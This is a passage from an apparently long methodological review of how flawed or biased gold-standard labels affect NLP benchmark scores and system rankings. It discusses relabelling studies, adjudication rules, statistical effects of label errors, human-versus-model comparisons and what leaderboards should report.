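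Annotators also agree more when they correct a program's output. The Penn Treebank project reported in 1993 that annotators agreed on 92.8% of part-of-speech tags when working from scratch and 96.5% when correcting a program's tags. It concluded that correction was faster and gave more consistent, better labels, and many later projects adopted the method. But two people who start from the same output will agree on every tag that neither of them changes, right or wrong. Disagreement fell by about half, and we can't tell from these two figures alone how much of that drop came from better labelling.

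Berzak and colleagues measured agreement without this problem on 300 newspaper sentences. Two people labelled each sentence from scratch, and then a separate reviewer checked each version.

| | Agreement from scratch (%) | Agreement after separate reviews (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part-of-speech tags | 94.78 | 95.65 |
| Links and relations | 88.32 | 90.33 |

The reviews removed about a sixth of the disagreements in both tasks. The rest may be real differences, gaps in the guidelines, or mistakes that the reviewers accepted, because people also anchor on other people's labels. In the experiment with learners' essays, reviewers kept 94.8% of a colleague's links and relations, while two people annotating from scratch agreed on 88.3%. The texts were different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

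Those experiments are ten years old and used programs that are now obsolete, but language models have made the practice more tempting. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models extract facts about a dataset, such as its licence, from the paper that introduces it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled in 30 fields for each of 102 papers, and at least three people rated every answer against the paper. They called the answer fully correct in 83.4% of their ratings. On the resulting gold standard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.861, while the best of the other systems, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.709. The paper leaves Claude Sonnet 4.5 out of its ranking because its score largely reflects agreement with its own output. When people started from another model's answers in a check on ten papers, the ranking stayed stable, but the model that supplied the answers still had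 some advantage and its family had a slight one.

### The 2026 review of word sense labels

The review by Philippov and colleagues is the best recent example of blind relabelling, because they scored the same predictions against the old and new labels. Three lexicographers relabelled the 363 items for which most versions of GPT-5.5 had predicted a different sense from the existing label, in a test set that a linguist had already corrected in 2022. The lexicographers saw neither the existing labels nor the models' predictions. Following a rule they had fixed beforehand, the researchers adopted any sense that at least two lexicographers chose and removed the item if no two agreed.

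The lexicographers changed the labels of 211 items and confirmed those of 96. The other 56 items had no majority for any sense and were removed from the test set. One corrected label was for a sentence about companies buying stakes in "auctioned fields". The old label was the sense of "field" as a cleared and usually enclosed piece of land, and the lexicographers unanimously chose the sense that covers oil fields.

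The review wasn't fully blind. Some words have dozens of senses, so the screen highlighted the senses that an earlier annotation or the models had judged plausible. The lexicographers didn't know where a highlight came from, and their instructions said that the right sense might not be highlighted. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that the highlights could still have influenced the choices and that they didn't measure this effect. They could measure it by having people review some items again without highlights. If there was an effect, it probably made the lexicographers agree more with each other and with the models, so the already low agreement on these items (a kappa of 0.537) may be too high.

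However, the lexicographers agreed with the existing label on 96 items where most versions of GPT-5.5 had disputed it. For a sentence about a "180-page negotiation text", they unanimously rejected the sense that all three leading models had chosen.

The next table shows how each system's predictions score against three versions of the labels. The predictions are the same in each comparison, and all three columns cover the 4,861 items that remained after the review. GPT-4o mini is an older, smaller language model, and ConSeC and SANDWiCH are specialised systems trained for the task on labelled text.

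| System | Original labels (%) | 2022 labels (%) | 2026 labels (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.2 | 81.0 | 82.7 |
| ConSeC | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 |
| Always the most frequent sense | 58.9 | 61.3 | 61.6 |

GPT-5.5 gained 10.2 points with the same answers. Its error rate was 8.2% on the 2022 labels and fell by nearly half on the 2026 labels. SANDWiCH, which had the highest score on the original labels, lost 1.4 points.

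The table doesn't show the effect of dropping the 56 items. GPT-5.5's answers differed from nearly all of their 2022 labels, so adding the items back would lower its score under those labels from 91.8% to about 90.8%. The one-point gain comes from removing questions that people couldn't settle, not from any system getting better at the task.

### Items that a model chose for review

Using GPT-5.5 to choose which items to review gives GPT-5.5 an advantage. If an old label is wrong and GPT-5.5 makes the same mistake, nobody reviews the item and the model keeps the point.

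Suppose 40 of a test set's 1,000 items have wrong labels. Two equally accurate systems, A and B, each give the right answer on 30 of the 40 and repeat the wrong label on the other 10, and their errors on these items are independent. If people reviewed every item, each system would gain 30 items and lose 10, so its accuracy would rise by 2.0 percentage points. If they reviewed only the items where A's answer differs from the label, A would gain 30 items and lose none, a rise of 3.0 points. On those 30 items, B would be right on 22.5 on average and repeat the wrong label on 7.5, a rise of only 1.5 points. The partial review would give A a false lead of 1.5 points.

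The data fit a smaller advantage of this kind. GPT-5.5 scored 3.8 points higher on the 2026 labels than on the 2022 labels, while Claude Fable 5 gained 3.3 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 2.8. GPT-5.5 moved from last of the three to first. Philippov and colleagues note that the differences among the three are too small to be statistically reliable. They add that Claude Fable 5 can't have influenced the choice of items, because it came out after GPT-5.5 had selected them.

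The corrections are therefore mostly real, but the exact size of the gains isn't reliable. GPT-5.5 went from wrong to right on 190 items and from right to wrong on only 5. Claude Fable 5's figures of 177 and 17 are better evidence, because the items were chosen for review based on GPT-5.5's disagreement with their labels. Even so, leading models tend to make the same choices, and the review would miss any mistakes they all share with the old labels.

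Including a random sample of items that no model flagged would remedy this. Philippov and colleagues didn't do so, and they make no claim about the error rate of the whole test set. As a partial substitute, they asked five model families that had played no part in the selection about the 4,554 unreviewed items. All five disputed the existing label on only 16 of them. This suggests that few errors that models can detect remain, but it provides no evidence about errors that models can't detect.

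### Earlier relabelling of names and relations

Before 2026, researchers had relabelled several well-known benchmarks using less blind procedures. In *CleanCoNLL*, Rücker and Akbik (2023) corrected the English data from the CoNLL-2003 competition, changing 7.0% of all labels and 9.4% of those in the test set. For example, in a football report that mentions "England manager Glenn Hoddle", they changed the label for "England" from location to organisation because the word refers to the team.

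To find errors, Rücker and Akbik divided the names in the data into 20 batches. For each batch, they trained a model on the sentences without those names and compared its predictions for the remaining sentences with the existing labels. The model could not have memorised labels for those names, so a mismatch was a useful sign of a possible error. The annotation was not blind, because the two researchers saw both the old label and the model's prediction when they decided each case. In the first round, they labelled the cases independently and agreed on 79.3%. After they refined the guidelines, one person labelled most of the remaining cases and passed on only the doubtful ones, 2.4% of the total, for a second opinion.

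Systems trained on the new labels reached an F1 of 97.1, but because the training labels changed too, this score doesn't directly measure how better test labels affect an unchanged system. With the old labels, 47% of a leading system's apparent errors were correct predictions, and with the new ones only 6% were. If the 6% rate holds at an F1 of 97.1, label errors account for only about 0.2 of the 2.9 missing points.

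That estimate relies on the researchers' own reading of the guidelines. They also audited 100 sentences and found about 10% of the names wrong or missing in the original data and about 1% in theirs. Two experts labelled the sentences independently, but all the sentences were ones where different versions of the data disagreed, so the audit couldn't find mistakes that every version shares. *NoiseBench* (2024) nevertheless uses the CleanCoNLL labels as its "noise-free" test set. That description seems too generous for labels that are largely one person's decisions.

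Relabelling changed TACRED much more. By about 2020 the best systems had levelled off at an F1 of around 71.5, and researchers wondered if this was the limit. Alt and colleagues had linguistically trained annotators relabel the 5,000 development and test sentences that 49 systems most often got wrong. More than half of these labels were wrong, and correcting them raised the systems' average F1 by eight points. When Stoica and colleagues relabelled the whole dataset in 2021, the average gain was 14.3 points.

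Alt and colleagues' eight points are a better guide to the effect on unchanged systems than the gain of 14.3 points, which includes the effect of new definitions, because Alt and colleagues did not change the training sentences. But they offered annotators the systems' own predictions as possible answers and chose sentences that systems got wrong, so their result has the same bias that GPT-5.5's selection of items introduces.

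| Relabelled benchmark | Labels changed | Reported effect on scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TACRED, 2021 | 23.9% | Average F1 up 14.3 points, partly because of new definitions |
| CoNLL-2003, 2023 | 7.0% | F1 of 97.1 for systems trained on the new labels |
| Word senses, 2026 | 4.3%, and another 1.1% of items removed | Leading models up 2.8 to 3.8 points, with the same predictions |

Philippov and colleagues also cite a 2025 project in which experts relabelled MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that developers commonly use to test language models. That project also found that correcting the labels changes the reported performance.

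### Agreement by decree

Stoica and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.77, compared with 0.54 for the original TACRED. Some of the improvement came from letting annotators report wrongly labelled entities. In about 5% of the sentences, one of the two entities was labelled with the wrong type, such as a law centre labelled as a person. The original annotators saw only relations that fitted the labelled types, so they couldn't choose the right one. The new annotators could report the error and get a different list of relations.

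Other improvements came from changing the rules, and it's worth looking at these changes one at a time.

The original scheme distinguished an organisation that chooses to be a member of another from one that belongs to it, as LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft. In several cases, Stoica and colleagues could tell which relation applied only by searching the internet, so they merged the two. This repairs the scheme, because annotators can't find a distinction that isn't in the sentence.

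The scheme also had a relation for the city where an organisation has its headquarters. Annotators couldn't tell whether "an organisation from" a city had its headquarters there, so Stoica and colleagues widened the relation to cover any branch or office. This made the question easier to answer, but users can no longer tell from the label where the headquarters are.

The third change concerned sentences such as "He is a native of Potomac". Both "born in" and "lives in" can be true, but the dataset allows only one label, so the researchers chose to treat "native" as always meaning birth. A system that answers "lives in" loses the point even though its reading is reasonable, just as it would if a single annotator who preferred "born in" had labelled the sentence. CleanCoNLL similarly always labels a named airport as an organisation, even in "the flight to Atlanta", where many readers would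 think of a place.

Aroyo and Welty's complaint that guidelines can force annotators to agree applies to the rule about "native" much more than to the merged relations. But if the rule is published, developers can give it to their systems, which they can't do with an annotator's personal habit. The ceiling then rises for every system that follows the rule, and the score measures how well systems apply a published convention.

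Agreement can fall below chance when a category has no definition. In the CroissantMiner data, annotators disagreed over whether a dataset's "publisher" meant the site that hosts it, the conference where the paper appeared or the authors' institution. Their chance-corrected agreement on this field was −0.09, where 0 is the level expected from random labelling. Each answer had at least three ratings, but extra ratings can't fix an undefined category. Arda and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the definition, not the annotators. A pilot that measured agreement on each field would have caught the problem.

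### How much power an adjudicator has

An adjudicator can become the single annotator again. How far this happens depends on what the adjudicator may change.

In the 70/20/10 collection, each item has two possible labels. Two independent annotators agree on 88.6% of the items, and an adjudicator decides the other 11.4%. If the adjudicator also judges those items independently, the result is the same as a majority vote of three people, with a ceiling of 0.929.

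Suppose the adjudicator always settles the 50/50 items in the same recognisable way. The adjudicator's preferred label becomes the gold label if both annotators choose it, which has a probability of 25%, or if they disagree, which has a probability of 50%. A system that has learned this habit gets 75% of the 50/50 items right instead of 50%, which raises its expected score by 2.5 points, from 0.929 to 0.954. With a single-annotator gold standard, learning a habit of this kind raised the expected score by five points, from 0.91 to 0.96, so using two blind annotators halves the gain.

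This calculation fails if the adjudicator can also overrule labels on which both annotators agree, because the adjudicator's habits can then affect every item. Oliveira and colleagues didn't let adjudicators delete a label that both annotators had given or add a new one, and they say this was to avoid a gold standard that reflected one person's opinion. They also used two adjudicators for the second half of the work and assigned documents to them at random. Because adjudicators couldn't add labels, a drug name that both annotators missed stays unlabeled, and only an audit can find such omissions.

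Philippov and colleagues avoided an adjudicator's habits by using a two-of-three rule instead, but the rule removed 29 items on which the lexicographers couldn't agree. If the benchmark is supposed to represent ordinary text, those items belong in it, with all three answers. Philippov and colleagues have published every reviewer's choices, so other researchers could still restore the items.

### Cost

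Blind labelling by several people is slow and expensive, so datasets built this way often have small test sets. SciNLP has 6,429 marked terms and 1,649 relations, but only a twentieth are for testing, about 320 terms and 80 relations. A score near 50 on 80 relations has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. A larger test set with somewhat worse labels could easily be more informative.

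If two annotators label each item and an adjudicator sees only the disagreements, the 70/20/10 collection needs about 2.1 labels per item. That is about 30% fewer than the 3 needed when three annotators vote on every item, and the ceiling is the same.

Reviewing only suspicious items saves far more work. Philippov and colleagues needed 1,089 judgements from their lexicographers, compared with 14,751 for the whole test set. Adding 300 random unflagged items would have taken another 900 judgements, bringing the total to about 13% of a full review. If the lexicographers had changed none of those 300 labels, the researchers could have said with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged labels were wrong. That would have answered most of the doubts about letting a model choose which items to review.

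Dataset builders can also reserve the most careful annotation for the test data. In NLPContributionGraph, 155 of the 442 articles are for testing. A second and third annotator working blind on those articles would add 310 article readings to the original annotator's 442, an increase of about 70% before any adjudication. That is a lot for a project with one postdoctoral researcher doing the labelling. Having the two new annotators label only a random 50 test articles would take 100 readings. This wouldn't produce a new gold standard, but it would show how far other careful readers differ from the original annotator.

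## What a limited gold standard does to comparisons between systems

People use benchmarks mainly to find out which of two systems is better. A score ceiling applies to every system, so the better one can still score higher. Whether it does depends on how the faults in the labels relate to the systems' answers.

### Label errors that have nothing to do with the systems

Take a task with two labels in which a share $e$ of the gold labels is wrong, and suppose the errors fall at random, whatever the systems answer. A system with true accuracy $s$ gets a point when both it and the label are right. It also gets a point when both are wrong, because with only two labels two wrong answers must be the same. Its observed score is therefore

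$$s' = s(1-e) + (1-s)e = e + (1-2e)\,s$$

Subtracting one system's score from another's removes the first $e$, which leaves

$$s'_1 - s'_2 = (1-2e)(s_1 - s_2)$$

As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the gap between two systems' scores shrinks, but the better system still scores higher on average. The table shows this for two systems with true accuracies of 95% and 92%.

| Wrong labels | Better system's score | Weaker system's score | Gap (points) | Test items needed, relative to perfect labels |
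| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 95.0 | 92.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 90.5 | 87.8 | 2.7 | 1.23 |
| 10% | 86.0 | 83.6 | 2.4 | 1.56 |
| 20% | 77.0 | 75.2 | 1.8 | 2.78 |
| 30% | 68.0 | 66.8 | 1.2 | 6.25 |

The last column is $1/(1-2e)^2$. The number of items needed to detect a gap grows with the variance of the item-by-item differences and falls with the square of the gap. Two systems can score differently on an item only if they give different answers. Wrong labels change which system gets the point on those items but not the number of such items, so the variance hardly changes.

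Suppose only the better system is right on 5% of the items, only the weaker one is right on 2%, and they give the same answer on the rest. With perfect labels, a developer needs about 600 items for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the developer needs about 950. If the systems are tested on separate sets of items, label errors also increase the variance, and having 10% of the labels wrong multiplies the required number of items by about 3.3.

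Label errors make a small test set more likely to rank two systems in the wrong order. On 200 items, the weaker system would score higher roughly 4% of the time with perfect labels and roughly 7% of the time with 10% of the labels wrong.

Wrong gold labels shrink the measured gap between two systems a little less when there are more than two labels, because a system's wrong answer often differs from the wrong gold label and so gets no credit. With ten labels and errors spread evenly over them, a gold standard with 10% wrong labels reduces the gap to 89% of its true size, compared with 80% for two labels.

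Real differences of judgement have the same effect as mistakes. If one randomly chosen annotator labels each item, the share of annotators who reject the most common label takes the place of $e$. The 70/20/10 collection has a ceiling of 0.91, so $e$ is 0.09, and a gap spread evenly over the collection shrinks to 82% of its size. The 50/50 items add only random variation to the measured gap.

However, label errors are probably not spread evenly. Only the items on which the systems give different answers affect the gap, and these tend to be hard items, where annotators make mistakes too. If 10% of all labels are wrong but 30% are wrong on those items, the three-point gap shrinks to 1.2 points, as the last row of the table shows. Alt and colleagues found that more than half of the labels were wrong on the TACRED sentences that 49 systems most often got wrong. In a two-label task, an error rate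 above 50% on the items where two systems differ would put the weaker one ahead.

### Labels that resemble one of the systems

Far fewer errors can reverse the ranking if they match one system's answers. Suppose the gold standard for the same two systems began as the weaker system's output, which people then corrected. On the 5% of items where only the better system is right, people miss the weaker system's mistake 40% of the time. On the 2% where only the weaker system is right, they wrongly replace its answer with the better system's 5% of the time. The better system is then scored as the only correct one on 5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.05 = 3.1% of items, and the weaker system on 5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.95 = 3.9%.

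The weaker system now leads by 0.8 points, although only 2.1% of all labels are wrong on these items. Random errors in 10% of the labels would have left the better system 2.4 points ahead. So an overall error rate isn't enough to judge whether a ranking is reliable. Berzak and colleagues measured this kind of advantage in gold standards made by correcting a program's output.

Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, found the same problem in a benchmark that was not meant to depend on one party's output. The benchmark tests systems that find personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in customer-service prompts in Hindi, Portuguese, Polish, Swedish, Chinese and Arabic. Two annotators, A and B, independently labelled nearly all of its 24,939 prompts. Adjudication was supposed to settle their disagreements but skipped some, and in 98.7% of those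 cases the software kept A's version. This happened on 10.6% of all prompts and 16.5% of the Arabic ones, and no description of the benchmark mentioned it.

The released gold standard's bias towards A came entirely from the default. In adjudicated disagreements, the gold standard matched B's labels 42.3% of the time and A's 38.5%.

Experts had also relabelled about a tenth of the prompts from scratch, which gave Kulshreshtha and colleagues a second gold standard. They had the shipped labels, A's, B's and the experts' for 2,628 prompts. The shipped labels exactly matched A's on 83.4% of these prompts and B's on 76.1%, while the experts' labels matched each annotator's on 70.5%.

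The researchers then treated each annotator's labels as a system's output and scored the same output against both the shipped gold standard and the experts' labels, using exact match. A's F1 fell from 91.62 against the shipped gold standard to 86.67 against the experts' labels, a drop of 4.95 points (95% confidence interval 3.23 to 6.27). B's fell from 88.79 to 86.79, a drop of 2.00 points (0.26 to 3.37).

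The drop in A's score was larger, so the comparison between the two changed as well.

| Language | A's lead over B, shipped gold standard | A's lead over B, experts' labels | Change in the lead (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six | +2.83 | −0.12 | 2.95 (1.97 to 3.87) |
| Hindi | +3.97 | −1.30 | 5.27 (2.64 to 8.05) |
| Portuguese | +4.59 | +0.18 | 4.42 (2.53 to 6.45) |
| Swedish | +4.47 | +0.94 | 3.53 (0.80 to 6.58) |
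| Arabic | +3.20 | +0.75 | 2.45 (−0.17 to 5.38) |
| Polish | −1.46 | −2.82 | 1.37 (−0.67 to 3.63) |
| Chinese | +1.75 | +0.73 | 1.02 (−0.87 to 2.80) |

A's overall lead disappears when the experts' labels replace the shipped ones. In Hindi B moves ahead, but its lead of 1.30 points is too small to be statistically reliable, and Kulshreshtha and colleagues don't claim that B is better. The choice of gold standard did change the comparison. After correction for the number of tests, the change is significant overall, in Hindi and in Portuguese, and falls just short of significance in Swedish.

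How far this applies to real systems is much less certain, because the outputs were human labels. The released gold standard contained copies of A's labels, and no independent system's output would be copied into it. Kulshreshtha and colleagues argue that the benchmark rewards any system whose conventions match A's. That follows only if the "A" labels share conventions, but the record doesn't identify the annotators, so "A" may be a position in the software that many people filled. If so, there were no shared conventions for a system to learn. The study is better evidence about gold standards that start from a model's output, because a later model from the same family could well share that model's conventions.

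The researchers tried to remove the copying by keeping only prompts on which the shipped labels matched neither annotator's. A's lead there was −0.09 points, but only 135 prompts remained, and the interval ran from −4.52 to 4.51. They also couldn't verify that the experts' sample was random. They haven't released the texts, which are confidential, so outsiders can't check the scores, and all three work for Centific, the company that made the benchmark. (Their findings are unflattering to it, which makes bias in its favour unlikely.)

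### Do rankings change in practice?

Correcting a benchmark's labels can change how systems rank. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller showed this in 2021, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, for classification tasks whose labels they had corrected with the help of an algorithm. In the word sense scores that Philippov and colleagues published in 2026, the same SANDWiCH predictions ranked first on the original labels and fourth on the newest ones.

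Two larger comparisons from 2026 found more stability. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used datasets in which people choose the better of two models' answers to the same request, and a model's score is its share of wins. In the first, MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. The two experts disagreed on half of the pairs, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 pairs on which the two members of each group agreed. Even there, the crowdworkers and the experts chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. In the second, MT-Bench, the benchmark's creators and a group of recruited experts chose opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparable cases.

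Yet in both datasets, the six models ranked in the same order whichever group's labels Jha used. The reversals mostly cancelled out. Replacing the experts with crowdworkers changed the MultiPref models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points. Jha calculates that two models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping places as a result. Four of the five neighbouring pairs were that close, so the unchanged order was partly luck.

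Jha warns that the result depends on having only six models. With more models in the same range, neighbouring scores are closer together, so a small shift is more likely to change the order of some models. The estimates assume that the models' scores are evenly spaced and that the shift between any two models has a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

| Models on the leaderboard | Gap between neighbours (points) | Estimated chance that at least one pair swaps |
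| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 4.0 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 0.9997 |

Jha trusts the larger figures because repeatedly resampling the real data also displaced a model 28% of the time. But the match looks like a coincidence. The real leaderboard is unevenly spaced, with two models only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates that this pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping. Applying the same calculation to all the real gaps gives about 60%, roughly twice what the resampling found, so the formula may exaggerate the risk. Jha is still right that on a long leaderboard with neighbours a point apart, some of them will probably change places when the annotators change. Such a swap matters mostly when it involves the top of the list or when a buyer treats a difference of one rank as meaningful.

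How annotators' ties are broken can matter as much as who the annotators are. The MultiPref ranking stayed the same under four of the five tie rules Jha tried. The fifth rule placed the first answer above a tie and a tie above the second answer, and it changed the ranks of four of the six models. Annotators had favoured the second answer more often, so this rule went against the general trend. Both this rule and the default of keeping Annotator A's labels depend on position, which has nothing to do with quality.

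In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) asked how much a ranking changes when some annotators are left out. Their method estimates each annotator's error rates, much as Dawid and Skene's does, but doesn't force a final label. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, the system gets 0.7 of a point, which is meant to stop a single vote from flipping an item from 0 to 1.

STABLEVAL was tested on four datasets. On MT-Bench, where two annotators agree only 53% of the time, the typical variation in a model's rank was 0.26 places with a majority vote, 0.22 with Dawid and Skene's method and 0.20 with STABLEVAL. These variations are small, and with every annotator included, the majority vote and STABLEVAL ranked the six models in the same order. Rankings never changed on two other datasets, which is unsurprising because each compares only two systems with very different scores.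 On the fourth, with 39 medical summaries and two annotators, STABLEVAL was slightly less stable than the majority vote (0.59 places against 0.50). STABLEVAL needs enough labels per annotator to estimate error rates.

Bonagiri and colleagues also offer a proof that majority voting is unstable whenever a single vote decides the label of some item. The proof works only if the systems' scores are close enough for that vote to change their ranking, a condition that appears in the proof sketch but not in the statement. Their simulations suggest that rankings of well-separated systems are hard to change. With 40% of the simulated annotators deliberately giving bad labels, majority voting still had a ranking accuracy of 98.8%.

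The rankings discussed so far average over all items. In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) looked separately at questions on which people agree and questions on which they don't. They tested six models that can process video, three from the Gemma 3 family and three from Qwen 2.5 VL, on 300 TikTok posts about a state election in Saxony. Annotators largely agreed on whether a post was political and whether it was about Saxony, but much less on whether it was intolerant, entertaining or thought-provoking.

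The researchers conclude that larger models do best where people agree but often lose to medium-sized ones where people disagree. The Gemma results support only the second claim. The medium-sized model was clearly closer than the largest to people's judgements of intolerance, with a Brier score of 0.17 against 0.31 (lower is better), but it also matched or slightly beat the largest on the two questions with high agreement. The Qwen results do show a reversal, since the medium-sized model had the lowest F1 of the three on both of those questions but the smallest error on intolerance.

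Even that reversal is hard to attribute to disagreement. Ruiz and colleagues divided the data by question rather than by item, so the contested questions also differ from the others in subject. They measured F1 on the first group and distance from the human label shares on the second, and a model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other for the same items. Scoring both groups with both measures would have shown how much the disagreement matters.

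### Comparing a system with people

Claims that a system outperforms humans are less reliable than comparisons between two systems, because the people usually haven't taken the same test as the system. Declerck and colleagues examined the human scores behind SuperGLUE, on which the best systems beat the human baseline on six of ten tasks.

On seven of the tasks, people had labelled only part of the test set. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, they labelled 100 of 3,245 items and scored 89.0, while the best system scored 92.4 on the full set. With so few items, the margin of error on the human score alone is about six points either way, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Pay also varied, from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and poorly paid people have less reason to read carefully. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension task for which nobody published the pay, people got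 18.2% of the yes/no decisions wrong.

The gold labels are a further problem. WiC is a SuperGLUE task in which people decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Declerck and colleagues gave six of its items to 25 participants at a conference in Copenhagen, and the majority disagreed with the gold label on three of them. For example, 18 of the 25 thought that "picture" means the same in "a depressing picture of life in Poland" and "no clear picture of himself", which the gold standard counts as wrong. The six items were not a random sample, but they show how people can lose points on a test of their own language.

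In 2019, Nangia and Bowman compared people and systems on GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, using only the items on which all five annotators agreed. People's advantage over systems grew by more than three points on average. Part of that increase is inevitable, because people will score well on items selected for human agreement. But on some tasks the systems also scored lower on these items than on the full test set. This is more telling, because unclear and wrongly labelled items should be harder for a system unless it has learned how the annotators tended to label them.

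A fairer test scores the system and a person against the same other people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to language models that rate software documents. In one dataset, six people rated how well programmers' notes explain why the code was changed. On the 200 notes with the most varied ratings, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.63 (Krippendorff's alpha), while people's agreement with each other was 0.40.

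GPT-4's large apparent lead over people arises partly because its ratings were compared with the median of six people's ratings, while each person's were compared with another individual's. A median is steadier than one person's rating and so easier to match. When the researchers held out one person at a time and compared that person with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57. GPT-4's remaining lead of 0.06 was not statistically significant.

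A second problem arises when a comparison uses only contested items. Choosing items because certain people disagreed on them guarantees that those people will do badly on them, while a newcomer isn't affected by the choice. He and colleagues demonstrated this with summaries of program code that three people had rated for content coverage. They put one of the three in the model's place and used the other two people's disagreement to decide which summaries were contested. The person in the model's place appeared to beat the others by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo, tested in the same way, beat them by only 0.26 and 0.30, so its apparent superiority on contested items was no more than a fourth human rater would have had.

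Across all items, the best model from each original study scored lower than the held-out person in all nine comparisons, though two of the differences weren't statistically reliable. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement. These results don't show that the models are poor judges of documentation, because "conciseness" is partly a matter of taste, and a model that consistently applied stricter standards than the panel would still score badly.

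### The system as one more annotator

If no gold standard deserves full trust, a system can simply join the annotators, and everyone is scored against everyone else. Bulla, Mongiovì and Gangemi (2025), in *Underperformance or Pluralism*, built a measure for this called F1-kappa. For each annotator in turn, it works as follows:

1. Take the share of the other annotators who gave each item the label in question. These shares replace the gold standard.
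2. On every item that the annotator marked, give credit equal to that share. Precision is the total credit divided by the number of items marked, and recall is the total credit divided by the sum of all the shares.
3. Calculate F1, then correct it for chance in the same way as kappa, using the F1 that random marking would produce.

Suppose the shares of other annotators who marked each of four items are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the annotator being scored marks the first and third. The credit is 1.5, precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75, recall is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. Random marking at the same rate would give 0.56, so F1-kappa is (0.67 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.25. A system that marks the first two items gets a credit of 2 and an F1-kappa of 0.75. To score a system, the researchers substitute its labels for each annotator's in turn and average the results, so the system and the people are compared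 with the same groups of annotators.

They applied this to Reddit posts in which annotators had marked moral values such as care, fairness and loyalty. GPT-4 scored 0.48 on average and the annotators 0.43. GPT-4 led on all five values, by only 0.02 on authority but 0.15 on purity.

This comparison is fair, and it corrects the impression of failure left by GPT-4's ordinary F1 of 0.55 on the task. But a score above the human average on F1-kappa shows only that a system is close to the middle of the group, not that it understands morality better than the annotators. A system that always gave the most common label would agree with people more than they agree with each other. Someone with an unusual but well-reasoned view of purity would score poorly.

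Nakamura and colleagues applied the same principle to the political science texts that the three of them had labelled. On the seven studies where they agreed most, their chance-corrected agreement with each other was 0.61. By the same measure, their agreement with the models ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, excluding the one weak model.

They also avoided selection bias by calling a text clear if two of the three students agreed on it, then comparing the models with the third student, whose label had played no part in the choice. On the same seven studies, the models matched the third student on 89% of the clear texts and 66% of the others. A model's answer is thus hardest to call wrong on the texts that people disagree about.

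Nakamura and colleagues argue that people's labels should no longer automatically take precedence when a model disagrees. This seems right for single contested texts, but the claim needs more care for whole datasets, because the benchmark was three students who were deliberately given no training and no discussion of difficult cases. The researchers acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. An average over 100 texts can also hide a mistake that a model makes consistently on one rare kind of text, which would matter a great deal when the model labels a million.

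Whether a model agrees with people as well as they agree with each other also depends on which people are doing the annotating. Jha had three open language models judge pairs of answers from MultiPref, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Validating one of these models against crowdworkers would therefore show higher agreement than validating it against experts.

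### What a leaderboard should report

A leaderboard usually reports one score per system. Four more pieces of information would let readers judge whether a difference between two scores is meaningful.

A leaderboard should report agreement between annotators before adjudication, broken down by language or category. In the personal information benchmark, agreement ranged from an F1 of 71.7 in Arabic to 87.8 in Chinese, so a system's scores in those two languages are not comparable. The leaderboard should also state how many people labelled each item and how their disagreements became one label. Kulshreshtha and colleagues suggest checking that rule by counting how often the final labels match each annotator's. A clear imbalance means that the rule favours some annotators over others.

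An estimated ceiling should appear next to the scores, preferably as a range. For tasks with one category per item and gold labels from single annotators, two independent labels per item on a sample are enough to estimate this range, because the ceiling lies between the agreement rate and its square root. A reader who knows that the ceiling is between 89 and 94 will interpret scores of 88 and 90 differently.

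Intervals should describe the difference between systems on the same items, since two scores can have overlapping intervals even when one system is reliably better. But intervals that come only from resampling the test items miss the uncertainty about the labels. Annotator A's lead of 2.83 points had an interval of 1.57 to 4.01, yet it vanished when the experts' labels replaced the shipped ones. Leaving out annotators at random, as Bonagiri and colleagues did, would capture some of that uncertainty, but not the part that comes from a guideline or default that affects all the labels.

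That is why the fourth item, scores under a second gold standard, is the most informative. The second gold standard doesn't have to cover the whole test set. The experts' labels covered about a tenth of the personal information benchmark, which was enough to measure the change in A's lead to within about one point. For single languages, with samples of 339 to 630 prompts, the margin was two or three points.

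Kulshreshtha and colleagues propose summarising the result as a "reference-sensitivity band", the most that a score might plausibly change under a different gold standard. Their band is 6.3 points, or 3.4 if calculated from B's score alone. Readers could easily misuse it by dismissing every smaller gap between systems. In Chinese, A's score fell by 7.06 points and B's by 6.04, but the gap between them changed by only 1.02. A new gold standard that lowers all scores together does not change the ranking, so a leaderboard should report the change in the gap between systems. If that gap disappears or changes sign, the leaderboard should list the two systems as tied.

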